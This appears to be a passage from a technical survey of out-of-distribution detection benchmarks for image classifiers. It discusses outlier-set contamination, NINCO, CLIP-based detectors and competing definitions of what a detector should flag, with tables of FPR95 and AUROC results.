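| Mahalanobis++ | No | 49.54 | 88.14 | 68.72 |
| Plain outlier exposure | Yes | 61.94 | 81.58 | 75.90 |
| VPC | Yes | 56.50 | 84.70 | 76.11 |
| RecOE | Yes | 36.32 | 91.06 | 75.69 |

Mahalanobis++ beat plain outlier exposure and VPC without using any outliers. RecOE beat all of them, but the post-hoc detectors ran on a classifier that was about 7 percentage points less accurate. Shen and colleagues also tried RecOE on the less accurate classifier without retraining it, learning only the two sets of directions. This gave an FPR95 of 46.78% and an AUROC of 88.18%, almost the same as for Mahalanobis++. Most of RecOE's advantage therefore came from retraining the network.

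Shen and colleagues' auxiliary data raise the fairness problem again. For ImageNet-1K, they used a version of ImageNet-21K, and they describe no step to remove classes that also appear in their test sets. Zhang and colleagues left ImageNet-1K out of their outlier-training tests because of this kind of overlap.

The CIFAR-10 tests still include iSUN and the resized LSUN files. Plain outlier exposure missed none of the outliers in either set, but it missed 44.9% of those in Places365, another set of scenes. The perfect results are probably due partly to how the images were shrunk. RecOE missed only 8.3% of the outliers in Places365, so its improvement there can't come from the resized files.

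Shen and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, with 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes and 800 others as auxiliary data. RecOE lowered FPR95 from 69.17% to 63.57% compared with plain outlier exposure, but AUROC also fell, from 85.78% to 80.78%. RecOE was therefore better at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images but worse on average over all thresholds.

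## How reliable are the outlier sets used with ImageNet?

CIFAR's images are tiny and cover at most 100 classes. Deployed systems usually see larger photographs of many more kinds of object, so researchers also began testing detectors on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes. Outliers are harder to find for ImageNet-1k because most photograph collections contain some of its classes, which include plates, poles, mushrooms and seashores as well as dog breeds.

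Detection also seemed to get harder with more classes. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) trained a network on random subsets of ImageNet's classes and tested MSP on each. FPR95, measured as the share of outliers missed, rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with 1,000. They attribute the rise to the larger number of classes, but mislabelled outliers may account for some of it. A photograph of a hayfield is a true outlier for a classifier trained without the class "hay", which most random subsets of 50 classes leave out, but it is mislabelled as an outlier when all 1,000 classes are used.

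### How researchers chose the outliers

Huang and Li also assembled four outlier sets that many later papers used:

- **iNaturalist:** 10,000 photographs of 110 kinds of plant that aren't ImageNet classes.
- **SUN:** 10,000 photographs of 50 natural scenes, such as forests and icebergs.
- **Places:** 10,000 photographs from 50 scene categories of another collection.
- **Textures:** all 5,640 images in a collection of surface patterns.

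The first three sets were built by choosing classes by name and then drawing images from them at random. This is quick, but a photograph can contain things that its class name doesn't cover.

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed another set, Species, in the paper that introduced the maximum logit. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) report in *In or Out?* that it has 700,000 photographs from the iNaturalist website, covering 1,316 species chosen because they are missing from the larger ImageNet-21K.

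Wang and colleagues, who developed ViM, had people check the images for their set, OpenImage-O. They started with 125,436 Flickr photographs from Open Images, a collection gathered without a list of classes. For each photograph, at least two people independently judged whether it belonged to any of the ten classes that an ImageNet classifier ranked most likely. The set contains the 17,632 photographs that every labeller who checked them judged to be outliers. The labellers could still miss an ImageNet object if the classifier did not rank its class in the top ten.

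Wang and colleagues also argue that a set with a single theme, such as Textures, is easy to "hack", because one trick can work on all of it. As a rough measure of this, they used one network to compare the best of nine detectors with the average of all nine. The gap in AUROC was 5.6 points on OpenImage-O, 10.5 on Textures and 14.4 on ImageNet-O.

### The bias in ImageNet-O

ImageNet-O has the largest gap partly because of how its images were selected. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) took the ImageNet-22K images that don't belong to ImageNet-1k, kept those that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence, and then picked 2,000 clear pictures by hand. The confidence filter was in effect MSP, so MSP had already failed on every image in the set.

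Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of all outliers, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the outliers that the first detector missed, it will miss 100% of the new set, while the second will still miss about 10%. The first would look much worse even though the two are equally good on outliers in general.

In Wang and colleagues' results, MSP and the Mahalanobis distance had similar AUROCs on OpenImage-O, at 84.2% and 83.1%. On ImageNet-O, MSP fell to 57.1% while the Mahalanobis distance reached 80.4%. Wang and colleagues conclude that scores based on logits lack information that the features contain. That may be right, since the Mahalanobis distance also scored 17.5 points higher on Textures, whose images weren't selected to fool MSP. But ImageNet-O's images were, so it can't be used to measure how large the difference is.

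Hendrycks and colleagues defend the selection by showing that the images also fool networks that were not used to choose them. A DenseNet-121, for example, detected them barely better than chance. However, Hendrycks and colleagues used MSP as the score for every network, so the experiment shows that different networks make the same mistakes under MSP. It does not show whether they would also make them under other scores.

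### Known classes in the outlier sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked these sets for contamination. They count an image as an outlier only if it shows no object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even in the background. They distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, the outlier class itself overlaps with a known class, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay". In incidental contamination, the outlier class doesn't overlap with a known class, but some of its images also show objects from one. For instance, the "striped" images in Textures often show zebras.

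They inspected 400 random images from each set and excluded unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample. The table gives the share of the remaining images that showed a known class. The "hard" and "easy" sets come from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, Galil and colleagues built COOD, and 360OpenSet uses classes from an earlier ImageNet competition. ImageNet-1K-OOD uses 1,000 random classes from ImageNet-21K.

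The last two columns come from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who later tested a strong classifier called EVA02-L on the full sets and on the audited samples with the known-class images removed. They report the same version of FPR95 for the best of 21 post-hoc detectors on each set.

| Outlier set | Images showing a known class (%) | FPR95, full set (%) | FPR95, cleaned sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
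| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 21.2 | 9.7 |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1 | 48.2 | 35.7 |
| COOD | 38.2 | 13.8 | 9.0 |
| Semantic Shift, hard | 41.6 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| Semantic Shift, easy | 53.4 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| Species | 57.0 | 40.2 | 15.1 |
| Places | 59.5 | 25.3 | 9.2 |

More than half of the images in Places, Species and the easy Semantic Shift set weren't outliers by this definition. The largest group in Species is fungi, which largely coincides with ImageNet's "mushroom" class. Wang and colleagues had already removed four patterns from Textures because they overlapped with known classes, such as "honeycombed" with "honeycomb", but Bitterwolf and colleagues still found known classes in 20% of the remaining images.

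Cleaning lowered FPR95 on every set, by up to 25 points. The cleaned samples have only 151 to 383 images each, so some of these figures could be off by several points. Errors of that size are too small to explain the change in the Semantic Shift Benchmark, where the gap between the hard and easy sets grew from 3 points to 17 after cleaning. Contamination had hidden most of the intended difference in difficulty between the two sets.

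Contamination can also penalise a better classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are a known class, and its confidence was high enough for the detector to accept the image. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the bat as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the detector rejected the image. The benchmark counted the transformer's result as an error and the ResNet-50's as a success.

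The application determines whether a detector should accept a picture of a bat because there are oranges behind it. Current detectors often reject such images. About 60% of the Places images showed something known, but EVA02-L's best detector accepted only 25% of the whole set, so it must have rejected more than half of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that a clean test set still matters, because on a contaminated one nobody would notice if a future model did recognise these objects.

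### How NINCO was built

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a clean and difficult set without looking at every image. Filtering ImageNet-21K by its category tree isn't enough, because the tree omits some relationships between classes. For example, the "police dog" class isn't listed under any other dog class, but most of its images show German shepherds, which are a known class.

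Their own set, NINCO (short for "No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They took 35 of the classes from Species and the rest from collections of food, household objects and scenes, or directly from websites. They built the set in three steps:

1. They checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia. They excluded the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet has a class called "orangutan", although the Latin name attached to that class covers only the Bornean species. They allowed the northern elephant seal because it isn't a sea lion.
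2. They looked at every image in the chosen classes, with a classifier's top five guesses beside it as a reminder of what to look for.
3. They removed any image in which a known object was even partly visible, along with ambiguous images and those that didn't show the outlier class at all, such as photographs of animal tracks.

The best detector on NINCO combined a pretrained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance. It missed 27.5% of outliers, averaged over the 64 classes, compared with 51.9% for MSP on the same network. ViM had been the best detector for this network on the older sets. The relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth place on those sets to second on NINCO. Contamination may have caused some of these changes in ranking, but NINCO also contains different kinds of outlier, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

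NINCO keeps its classes separate, so it can also be used to find which classes a detector misses. The best detector missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels. A similar transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a "fur seal" class, labelled 92% of the seals correctly. The seals can therefore be distinguished from sea lions in principle, even if a network that has learned only "sea lion" accepts them as in-distribution.

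Bitterwolf and colleagues also provide 17 kinds of artificial image that any detector should reject, such as the plain black frames a broken camera might produce. They suggest that a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. On one ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. ViM and both versions of the Mahalanobis distance each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. These are some of the best detectors on natural photographs, so a high score on NINCO doesn't guarantee that a detector will reject a blank image.

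### Outliers from inside ImageNet

NINCO's photographs still mostly come from sources other than ImageNet, so a detector could use differences in style or camera to flag them. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this by looking for outliers in ImageNet's own validation set. They started with ReImageNet, which relabelled all 50,000 validation images and assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 of them.

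For each of these images, annotators had a description from the language model GPT-5.4, results from reverse image searches, the original label, the most similar known classes according to an image-text model, and a list of classes often confused with the original label. Two annotators judged each image separately. If they disagreed, a third joined them, and the image received a verdict only if all three agreed.

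They confirmed 655 images as outliers, covering 522 kinds of object. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". They found an ImageNet class in another 962 images and couldn't decide on the remaining 980. Of the 474 images that ReImageNet's annotators had marked as belonging to no ImageNet class, 197 did show one. Evidently, even experts who know the label set can disagree about what counts as an outlier.

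With EVA02-L and the best of the 21 detectors for each set, FPR95 was 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, 16.9% on NINCO and 1.2% on the iNaturalist plants. Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best detectors using the test results, so these figures are optimistic. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, plain MSP had an FPR95 of 70.5%, only 5.5 points higher than the best detector.

There are two reasons not to treat 65% as a typical failure rate. First, ImageNet's human checkers had once accepted every image in the set as a member of a known class, so the set is biased towards outliers that fool people, much as ImageNet-O is biased towards outliers that fool a ResNet-50. Second, ImageNet's training images presumably contain similar mistakes. If some of them show barbs labelled "electric ray", the classifier was trained to give barbs that label, and a detector that accepts another barb is consistent with that training.

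### Detecting outliers with words

Image-text models such as CLIP can classify pictures without training on ImageNet. The developer supplies the names of the known classes, and the model picks the name that best fits the image. Detectors for these models work similarly.

Let $h(x)$ be the model's vector for an image and $t$ its vector for a name, both scaled to length one. The strength of the match is

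$$a(x,t) = \exp\left(\frac{h(x)^\top t}{\tau}\right)$$

where Rozumnyi and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ to 0.01. **MCM**, or maximum concept matching, is the equivalent of MSP. It divides the best match by the sum of the matches with all known names $t_c$:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = -\max_c \frac{a(x,t_c)}{\sum_j a(x,t_j)}$$

**NegLabel** adds a list of negative labels $\hat t_m$, which name things outside the known classes, and measures how much of the total match goes to the known names:

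$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = -\frac{\sum_c a(x,t_c)}{\sum_c a(x,t_c) + \sum_m a(x,\hat t_m)}$$

Suppose the photograph of the barb has a similarity $h(x)^\top t$ of 0.25 with "electric ray", 0.22 with "goldfish" and much less with every other known name. MCM gives "electric ray" a probability of 95%, so it treats the fish as a known class. Adding "bulldozer" as a negative label, with a similarity of 0.10, still leaves the known names with more than 99.99% of the total. If the list includes "barb", with a similarity of 0.28, their share drops to 5% and the detector flags the fish. NegLabel therefore works well only if its list contains a label close to the outlier.

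The original NegLabel list consists of the WordNet words least similar to the known class names. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared this with a list from GPT-5.4, which they asked for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class. They also tried the outliers' true names, which a developer wouldn't have, to see how well the models could do with a perfect list. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over eight image-text models.

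| Negative labels | Fi-ImageNet-1k | NINCO | iNaturalist plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 79.7 | 60.9 | 41.8 |
| WordNet words | 74.6 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| Generated relatives | 58.6 | 50.4 | 40.4 |
| WordNet words and generated relatives | 58.8 | 40.7 | 5.2 |
| True names of the outliers | 13.8 | 5.3 | not available |

The best model on Fi-ImageNet-1k, SigLIP2-g, missed 51.3% of the outliers with the generated labels and 6.0% with the true names. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models' features are good enough and that the vocabulary limits detection. This agrees with Fort and colleagues' finding that CLIP separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 far better when given the names of the outlier classes.

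No list was best on every set. The generated relatives helped most on Fi-ImageNet-1k but barely improved on MCM for the iNaturalist plants, where the WordNet words gave almost perfect detection. Choosing a list therefore also tunes the detector to the outliers one expects. Rozumnyi and colleagues set the length of both lists using results on Fi-ImageNet-1k itself, although the number of generated labels made little difference over a wide range. GPT-5.4 also helped to identify the outliers, which may give the list it generated a small advantage.

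### Splitting ImageNet's own classes

ImageNet-X takes both its known classes and its outliers from ImageNet, so the two groups don't differ in source. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a paper on testing image-text detectors under realistic conditions. They sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 558 parent categories from WordNet and divided the classes within each category between the two groups. For example, Dalmatians are a known class and Great Pyrenees dogs are outliers. Each group has 500 classes and 25,000 test images.

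The table gives AUROC in percent for four of the nine CLIP-based detectors tested. The "easier sets" are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and the "harder sets" are NINCO and the hard Semantic Shift set. CLIPN and NegPrompt also use text meant to match outliers, and NegPrompt learns its text from 16 example images per known class.

| Detector | Easier sets | Harder sets | ImageNet-X |
|---|---|---|---|
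| MCM | 90.52 | 63.72 | 74.32 |
| NegLabel | 94.83 | 70.44 | 72.15 |
| CLIPN | 93.76 | 82.51 | 77.08 |
| NegPrompt | 92.73 | 76.91 | 80.95 |

NegLabel ranked first of the nine methods on the easier sets but eighth on ImageNet-X, behind MCM. This fits the vocabulary results, since a list of words far from every known class is unlikely to help detect an unknown breed of dog.

Most of the detectors did better on ImageNet-X than on the "harder sets", which is surprising given how close ImageNet-X's classes are to the known ones. Contamination may be part of the reason. Noda and colleagues pooled the harder sets, and about 90% of the pooled images come from the hard Semantic Shift set. In the audit, 42% of that set's images showed a known class.

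ImageNet-X also has limitations. It has 558 parent categories for 1,000 classes, so many categories must contain only one class, and some outliers are not closely related to any known class. The split relies on ImageNet's labels, so a photograph of an unknown object can still show a known one in the background. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has already learned all 1,000 classes, so researchers have to retrain it on the known half before using it.

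### A dataset made for the purpose

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) took new photographs for *ICONIC-444* instead of reusing an existing collection. The dataset has 3.1 million images in 444 classes, mostly foods such as nuts, grains and beans. An industrial sorting machine dropped the objects one after another past a camera, against a blue background.

This made contamination much easier to prevent. They ran one class through the machine at a time and cleaned it between runs. Each image shows a single object, and no object appears twice. They then used classifiers to find suspicious images and checked those by hand.

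They defined four tasks, in which a classifier learns to recognize 7 almond products, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seed and kernel, or 324 foods. The near outliers are other foods, and the far ones are things like glass and stones. There are also "extreme" outliers from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places and Textures, and 25 kinds of artificial image.

Krumpl and colleagues argue that a food producer can't afford to throw away 5% of good products, so they also report FPR99, the share of outliers missed when the detector accepts 99% of known objects. Reliable estimates at such a strict threshold need a large test set. The table shows average percentages across the four tasks and two types of network for MSP and Gram. Gram uses activations from several layers and was the best of the 22 detectors they tested.

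| Outliers | MSP, FPR95 | MSP, FPR99 | Gram, FPR95 | Gram, FPR99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 68.8 | 87.8 | 35.7 | 54.6 |
| Far | 60.7 | 82.5 | 19.8 | 36.9 |
| Extreme | 57.2 | 75.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Even Gram made mistakes that a person wouldn't. On the almond task with one of the networks, it accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts at the 95% threshold.

The detectors rank very differently on ICONIC-444 than on ImageNet. When Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on the near outliers for ImageNet-1k, Gram had an AUROC of 61.7%, while ASH had the highest of the post-hoc detectors, at 78.2%. On ICONIC-444's near outliers, Gram had the highest AUROC, at 88.1%, and ASH did slightly worse than MSP. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that uniform photographs of single objects produce more orderly features, which favours detectors that use those features. The blue background may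 also help with the extreme outliers. Ordinary photographs lack the background that all the known objects share, so a detector that responds to low-level patterns could reject those photographs without recognising anything in them, though MSP still accepted more than half.

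## Should a detector flag an altered image of a known class?

Suppose a classifier has learned to label photographs as "dog" or "car", and it is given a pencil sketch of a dog. "Dog" is still the right label, but the classifier wasn't trained on sketches and may well get it wrong. A blurred photograph of a dog poses the same problem in a milder form. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag such images, and some tests reward flagging them while others reward accepting them.

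### What each side wants flagged

Most researchers want a detector to flag only new classes. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurry dog unknown. They add that a system usually withholds the classifier's answer when the detector flags an image, so flagging every sketch throws away the correct answers. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that treating altered images as outliers contradicts a basic aim of machine learning, which is to build models that work beyond their training data.

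According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, the minority who would flag any change argue that classifiers usually become much less accurate on altered images. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) add in *Expecting The Unexpected* that flagging an altered image may be easier than classifying it correctly. A post-hoc detector can flag these images without affecting the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, whereas training a classifier to cope with altered images may reduce that accuracy.

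Averly and Chao reject both rules because neither depends on how the classifier labels the sketch. Under their model-specific definition, a detector for classifier $f$ should accept an image $x$ with true label $y$ if $f(x) = y$ and flag it if $f(x) \neq y$. Images of new classes always count as errors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) similarly describes the purpose of detection as filtering out images that the model can't handle properly.

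The table shows what each definition requires of a detector for the dog-and-car classifier.

| Image | Classifier's label | Flag new classes | Flag any change | Flag this model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a dog | Dog | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Ordinary photograph of a dog | Car | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Sketch of a dog | Dog | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Sketch of a dog | Car | Accept | Flag | Flag |
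| Photograph of a teapot | Either | Flag | Flag | Flag |

Averly and Chao treat the other two definitions as special cases of their own. Under their definition, a detector should accept every sketch if the classifier never mislabels a known class, and flag every sketch if the classifier labels all ordinary photographs correctly and all sketches wrongly.

### Why ordinary dataset pairs can't show what was detected

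An image's class can be known or new, and its appearance can be familiar or changed, which gives four combinations. An ordinary test pair such as CIFAR-10 against SVHN covers only two of them, because class and appearance change together. A score can therefore separate the two datasets by responding to either change. *Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains* (2023) notes that most methods for detecting new classes assume that known classes will look the same in use as in training.

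Yang and colleagues showed that a detector can separate MNIST digits from outliers almost perfectly by appearance alone. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer of an MNIST classifier, which mostly reflect an image's style, and modelled how these values vary across the training digits. Using only this model as a detector, they got an AUROC of 99.8% or higher on all six outlier sets. MSP reached only 88.8% on the hardest set, the printed characters of notMNIST.

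### Separating the two shifts with DomainNet

Hsu and colleagues tested all four combinations using DomainNet, which has images of the same 345 classes in several styles. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 classes. They then tested detectors on photographs of the other 172 classes, and on sketches, infographics and quick drawings of both groups of classes. They counted all of these as outliers, including sketches of known classes.

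The table gives AUROC in percent for MSP, ODIN and the detector that Hsu and colleagues proposed, all without any tuning on outliers.

| Outliers | What changes | MSP | ODIN | Hsu and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | Class | 75.1 | 69.9 | 69.8 |
| Sketches of known classes | Appearance | 75.5 | 80.7 | 84.5 |
| Sketches of new classes | Both | 81.8 | 85.7 | 89.1 |
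| Quick drawings of known classes | Appearance | 78.8 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| Quick drawings of new classes | Both | 80.5 | 96.9 | 97.4 |

Hsu and colleagues conclude that new classes are hardest to detect when the appearance stays the same. But for MSP, photographs of new classes were about as hard to detect as sketches of known ones. The two detectors meant to improve on MSP were better at flagging changes in appearance but worse at flagging new classes in photographs.

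ODIN had an AUROC of 96.9% on quick drawings of new classes and 96.4% on quick drawings of known classes, so almost all of its success on the new classes could have come from the drawing style. A researcher who used an ordinary pair, with only the drawings of new classes as outliers, would miss this and could conclude that ODIN is excellent at detecting new classes.

These results don't show that ODIN was wrong to flag the drawings. Hsu and colleagues report that the classifier labelled about 74% of ordinary photographs correctly, but they give no accuracy for the drawings. If the classifier mislabelled most of them, ODIN was right to flag them under Averly and Chao's definition.

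### Reducing covariate shift with ImageNet-OOD

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky took the opposite approach in *ImageNet-OOD*. They looked for new classes whose images resemble ImageNet-1k's as closely as possible, so they took their outliers from ImageNet-21K, which its makers had collected in the same way. Most of the work lay in removing unsuitable classes:

1. They removed the 1,000 known classes and every class above or below them in WordNet's hierarchy. "Frozen dessert" went because it includes the known class "ice cream".
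2. They removed all living things, because WordNet classifies them inconsistently. For example, it doesn't place cattle under "herbivore".
3. They removed classes that a classifier might reasonably group with known ones. A network trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably just an unusual animal.
4. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones by sight. This ruled out the viola, which looks like a violin, and the aqualung, because nearly every picture of one shows a scuba diver.
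5. They spent another six hours removing mislabelled images.

This left 31,807 images in 637 classes. They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks and averaged the results. The first two columns below compare ordinary ImageNet images with outliers from OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD. The last column compares ImageNet-R, which contains artistic and other unusual depictions of known classes, with ImageNet-OOD. A detector does well there if it ranks images of new classes as more unusual than altered images of known ones. Max-Cosine uses the angle between an image's features and each class's weights, and ASH-B is another version of ASH. All figures are AUROC in percent.

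| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD, with ImageNet-R as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

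ASH-B was 5.5 points ahead of MSP on OpenImage-O but 0.3 points behind it on ImageNet-OOD. ViM's 4.3-point lead over MSP also disappeared. In the last column, every detector scored below 50%, so they all tended to rank an unusual picture of a known class as stranger than an ordinary picture of a new class. MSP came closest to ranking them correctly.

The maximum logit's small gain over MSP came from ranking *misclassified* ImageNet images as more familiar, which raises AUROC because the standard test counts them as in-distribution. It didn't rank new classes as more unusual than MSP did. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested how well the detectors separated correctly classified images from everything else, MSP scored 86.9% and the maximum logit 84.1%.

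OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD differ in content as well as in source, so covariate shift may not explain the whole change between the first two columns. ImageNet-OOD has no animals or plants, so it also can't be used to test how well a detector would flag an unknown breed of dog.

A further experiment helps with the first problem by using a separate network, trained without ImageNet, to measure how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet image. Energy, ViM and ReAct were still better at flagging ImageNet-R images than images of new classes at similar distances.

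The effect also appears within a single photograph. ResNet-50 labelled a picture of an ostrich correctly with almost 100% confidence, and all the scores ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After the researchers zoomed in, ResNet-50 still labelled the picture correctly, with 98% confidence. MSP ranked the zoomed picture as more familiar than 95% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but ViM and ReAct ranked it as more familiar than only about 61%.

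They also ran the detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so its scores should not distinguish one set of images from another. On ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was about 50%, which is chance level. But the detectors tended to flag blurred images as outliers and to rank noisy ones as especially familiar. Some of the response to blur and noise therefore comes from the network's structure and the scoring function, not from what the network has learned about objects.

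### Requiring the detector to accept altered images

Yang and colleagues introduced full-spectrum detection, which counts both ordinary and altered images of known classes as in-distribution. The detector has to accept all of them while flagging images of new classes.

For the MNIST classifier, the known images also included 9,298 handwritten digits from USPS and 26,032 house numbers from SVHN. House numbers are outliers for a CIFAR classifier, but here they count as known because they show digits. With these additions, MSP's AUROC on notMNIST fell from 88.8% to 32.5%, which means MSP usually ranked the known digits as more unusual than notMNIST's printed characters. House numbers made up more than half of the known images, and they look much less like MNIST than notMNIST does.

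Yang and colleagues proposed a score called SEM to correct for appearance. Let $p(x)$ be the likelihood of the features from the network's last layers, and $p(x_n)$ the likelihood of the style statistics from its first layer. With higher values for more unusual images, the score is

$$S_{\text{SEM}}(x) = \log p(x_n) - \log p(x)$$

A house number's features are unusual partly because its style is unusual. If style and content are independent, subtracting the style part should leave mainly the part that depends on content. With this approach, SEM reached 96.7% on notMNIST in the full-spectrum test. However, subtracting style removes information that helps detect very different outliers. In the standard test, SEM's AUROC on textures was 77.3%, compared with 99.3% for MSP.

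Zhang and colleagues built a larger version for OpenOOD v1.5. They kept the ImageNet outlier sets and added three collections of altered images to the known group. They drew 10,000 damaged photographs at random from ImageNet-C, across 15 kinds of damage and five strengths. They used both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 in full. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of photographs collected in much the same way as the originals.

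The table gives AUROC in percent for three detectors on a ResNet-50. GradNorm computes its score from gradients, and SHE compares an image's features with those of training images.

| Detector | Near outliers, standard | Near outliers, full-spectrum | Far outliers, standard | Far outliers, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 72.3 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
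| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 90.9 | 83.0 |

Most of the detectors tested lost more than 10 points on near outliers. The outliers hadn't changed, so the whole loss came from the detectors giving high OOD scores to altered images of known classes.

The size of the loss depends on how many altered images the test contains. AUROC is an average over the known images, so the full-spectrum figure is a weighted average of the figures for ordinary and altered images:

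$$A_{\text{full}} = w\,A_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{altered}}$$

The test has 45,000 ordinary images and about 50,000 altered ones, so $w$ is about 0.47. This gives MSP an $A_{\text{altered}}$ of about 47% on near outliers, slightly worse than guessing and close to the 48% it scored with ImageNet-R in the ImageNet-OOD experiments. If only one known image in ten were altered, the full-spectrum figure would be about 73%, a loss of 3 points instead of 15. The loss would therefore be smaller than the benchmark shows for a developer who expects few altered images.

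The detector is only partly responsible for the loss. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% on ordinary images to 54.4% on the full group, which implies that it labelled only about 35% of the altered images correctly. The full-spectrum test still counts flagging the other 65% as a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues found that MOS and AugMix helped. MOS, a detector that sorts the classes into broader groups and uses both levels, had the smallest drop in AUROC, from 72.9% to 66.2% on near outliers. AugMix, which trains the classifier on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised SHE's AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best full-spectrum result on near outliers, and raised accuracy by about 3 points. Outlier exposure is less promising here because it lowered accuracy on altered images in the tests by Li and colleagues.

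Researchers still use the full-spectrum test. In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) present a detector that divides an image into parts, classifies each one, and checks whether that combination of labels occurred in training. On two transformer networks, it beat a recent competing detector by about 3.5 points of AUROC in the full-spectrum test. In the standard test, it led by 2.1 points on one network and 0.7 on the other.

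### Judging the detector by the classifier's mistakes

Averly and Chao measured how often two classifiers labelled altered images correctly and how often MSP accepted those images. They set MSP's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of known classes. ImageNet-A contains photographs that its makers chose because classifiers had mislabelled them. All figures are percentages.

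| Altered images | ResNet-50, correct | ResNet-50, accepted | CLIP, correct | CLIP, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4 | 93.9 | 59.5 | 95.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 71.6 | 60.6 | 92.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1 | 65.7 | 35.5 | 78.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0 | 81.5 | 22.8 | 89.5 |

Neither flagging all of these images nor accepting all of them works well. Flagging everything in ImageNet-V2 would discard correct ResNet-50 predictions for 72% of the images, while accepting everything in ImageNet-Sketch would let through wrong predictions for 76%. MSP did poorly on the sketches, accepting 65.7% of them although the classifier labeled only 24.1% correctly. At least 41.6% were therefore both accepted and misclassified.

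The table also shows a problem with flagging every change. CLIP labelled far more of the ImageNet-R images correctly than ResNet-50 did, and MSP accepted more of the images with CLIP. A test that required all of these images to be flagged would therefore give CLIP a worse score than ResNet-50, even though CLIP classified them more accurately.

MSP nevertheless did better than most of the newer scores at separating correctly labelled images from mislabelled ones, both ordinary and altered. No single score was best at detecting new classes. Averly and Chao also changed the threshold so that it accepted 95% of the *correctly labelled* ordinary images. Mislabelled images tend to look unusual, so leaving them out allows a stricter threshold. Every detector then caught more of the new classes, and MSP improved most, reaching about the same level as the others.

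The main drawback of the model-specific definition is that each classifier gets a different test. The same sketch may count as acceptable for one network and as an error for another, so detection results are hard to compare between networks. The definition also counts lucky guesses as acceptable. If a network's only choices were "dog" and "car" and it guessed at sketches, it would label about half of them correctly, and the detector would have to accept those guesses.

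### Flagging many kinds of change

In BROAD, a benchmark by Guille-Escuret and colleagues, a detector should flag almost any departure from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its 12 datasets cover five kinds of change: new classes, adversarial attacks, computer-generated images, severe damage such as blur or snow, and photographs that show two or more known classes. In their example of the last kind, a system that looks for dangerous objects labels a picture of a knife and a hat as "hat" and passes it as safe.

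The table gives AUROC in percent on a vision transformer. The third detector averages the Mahalanobis distance over all layers.

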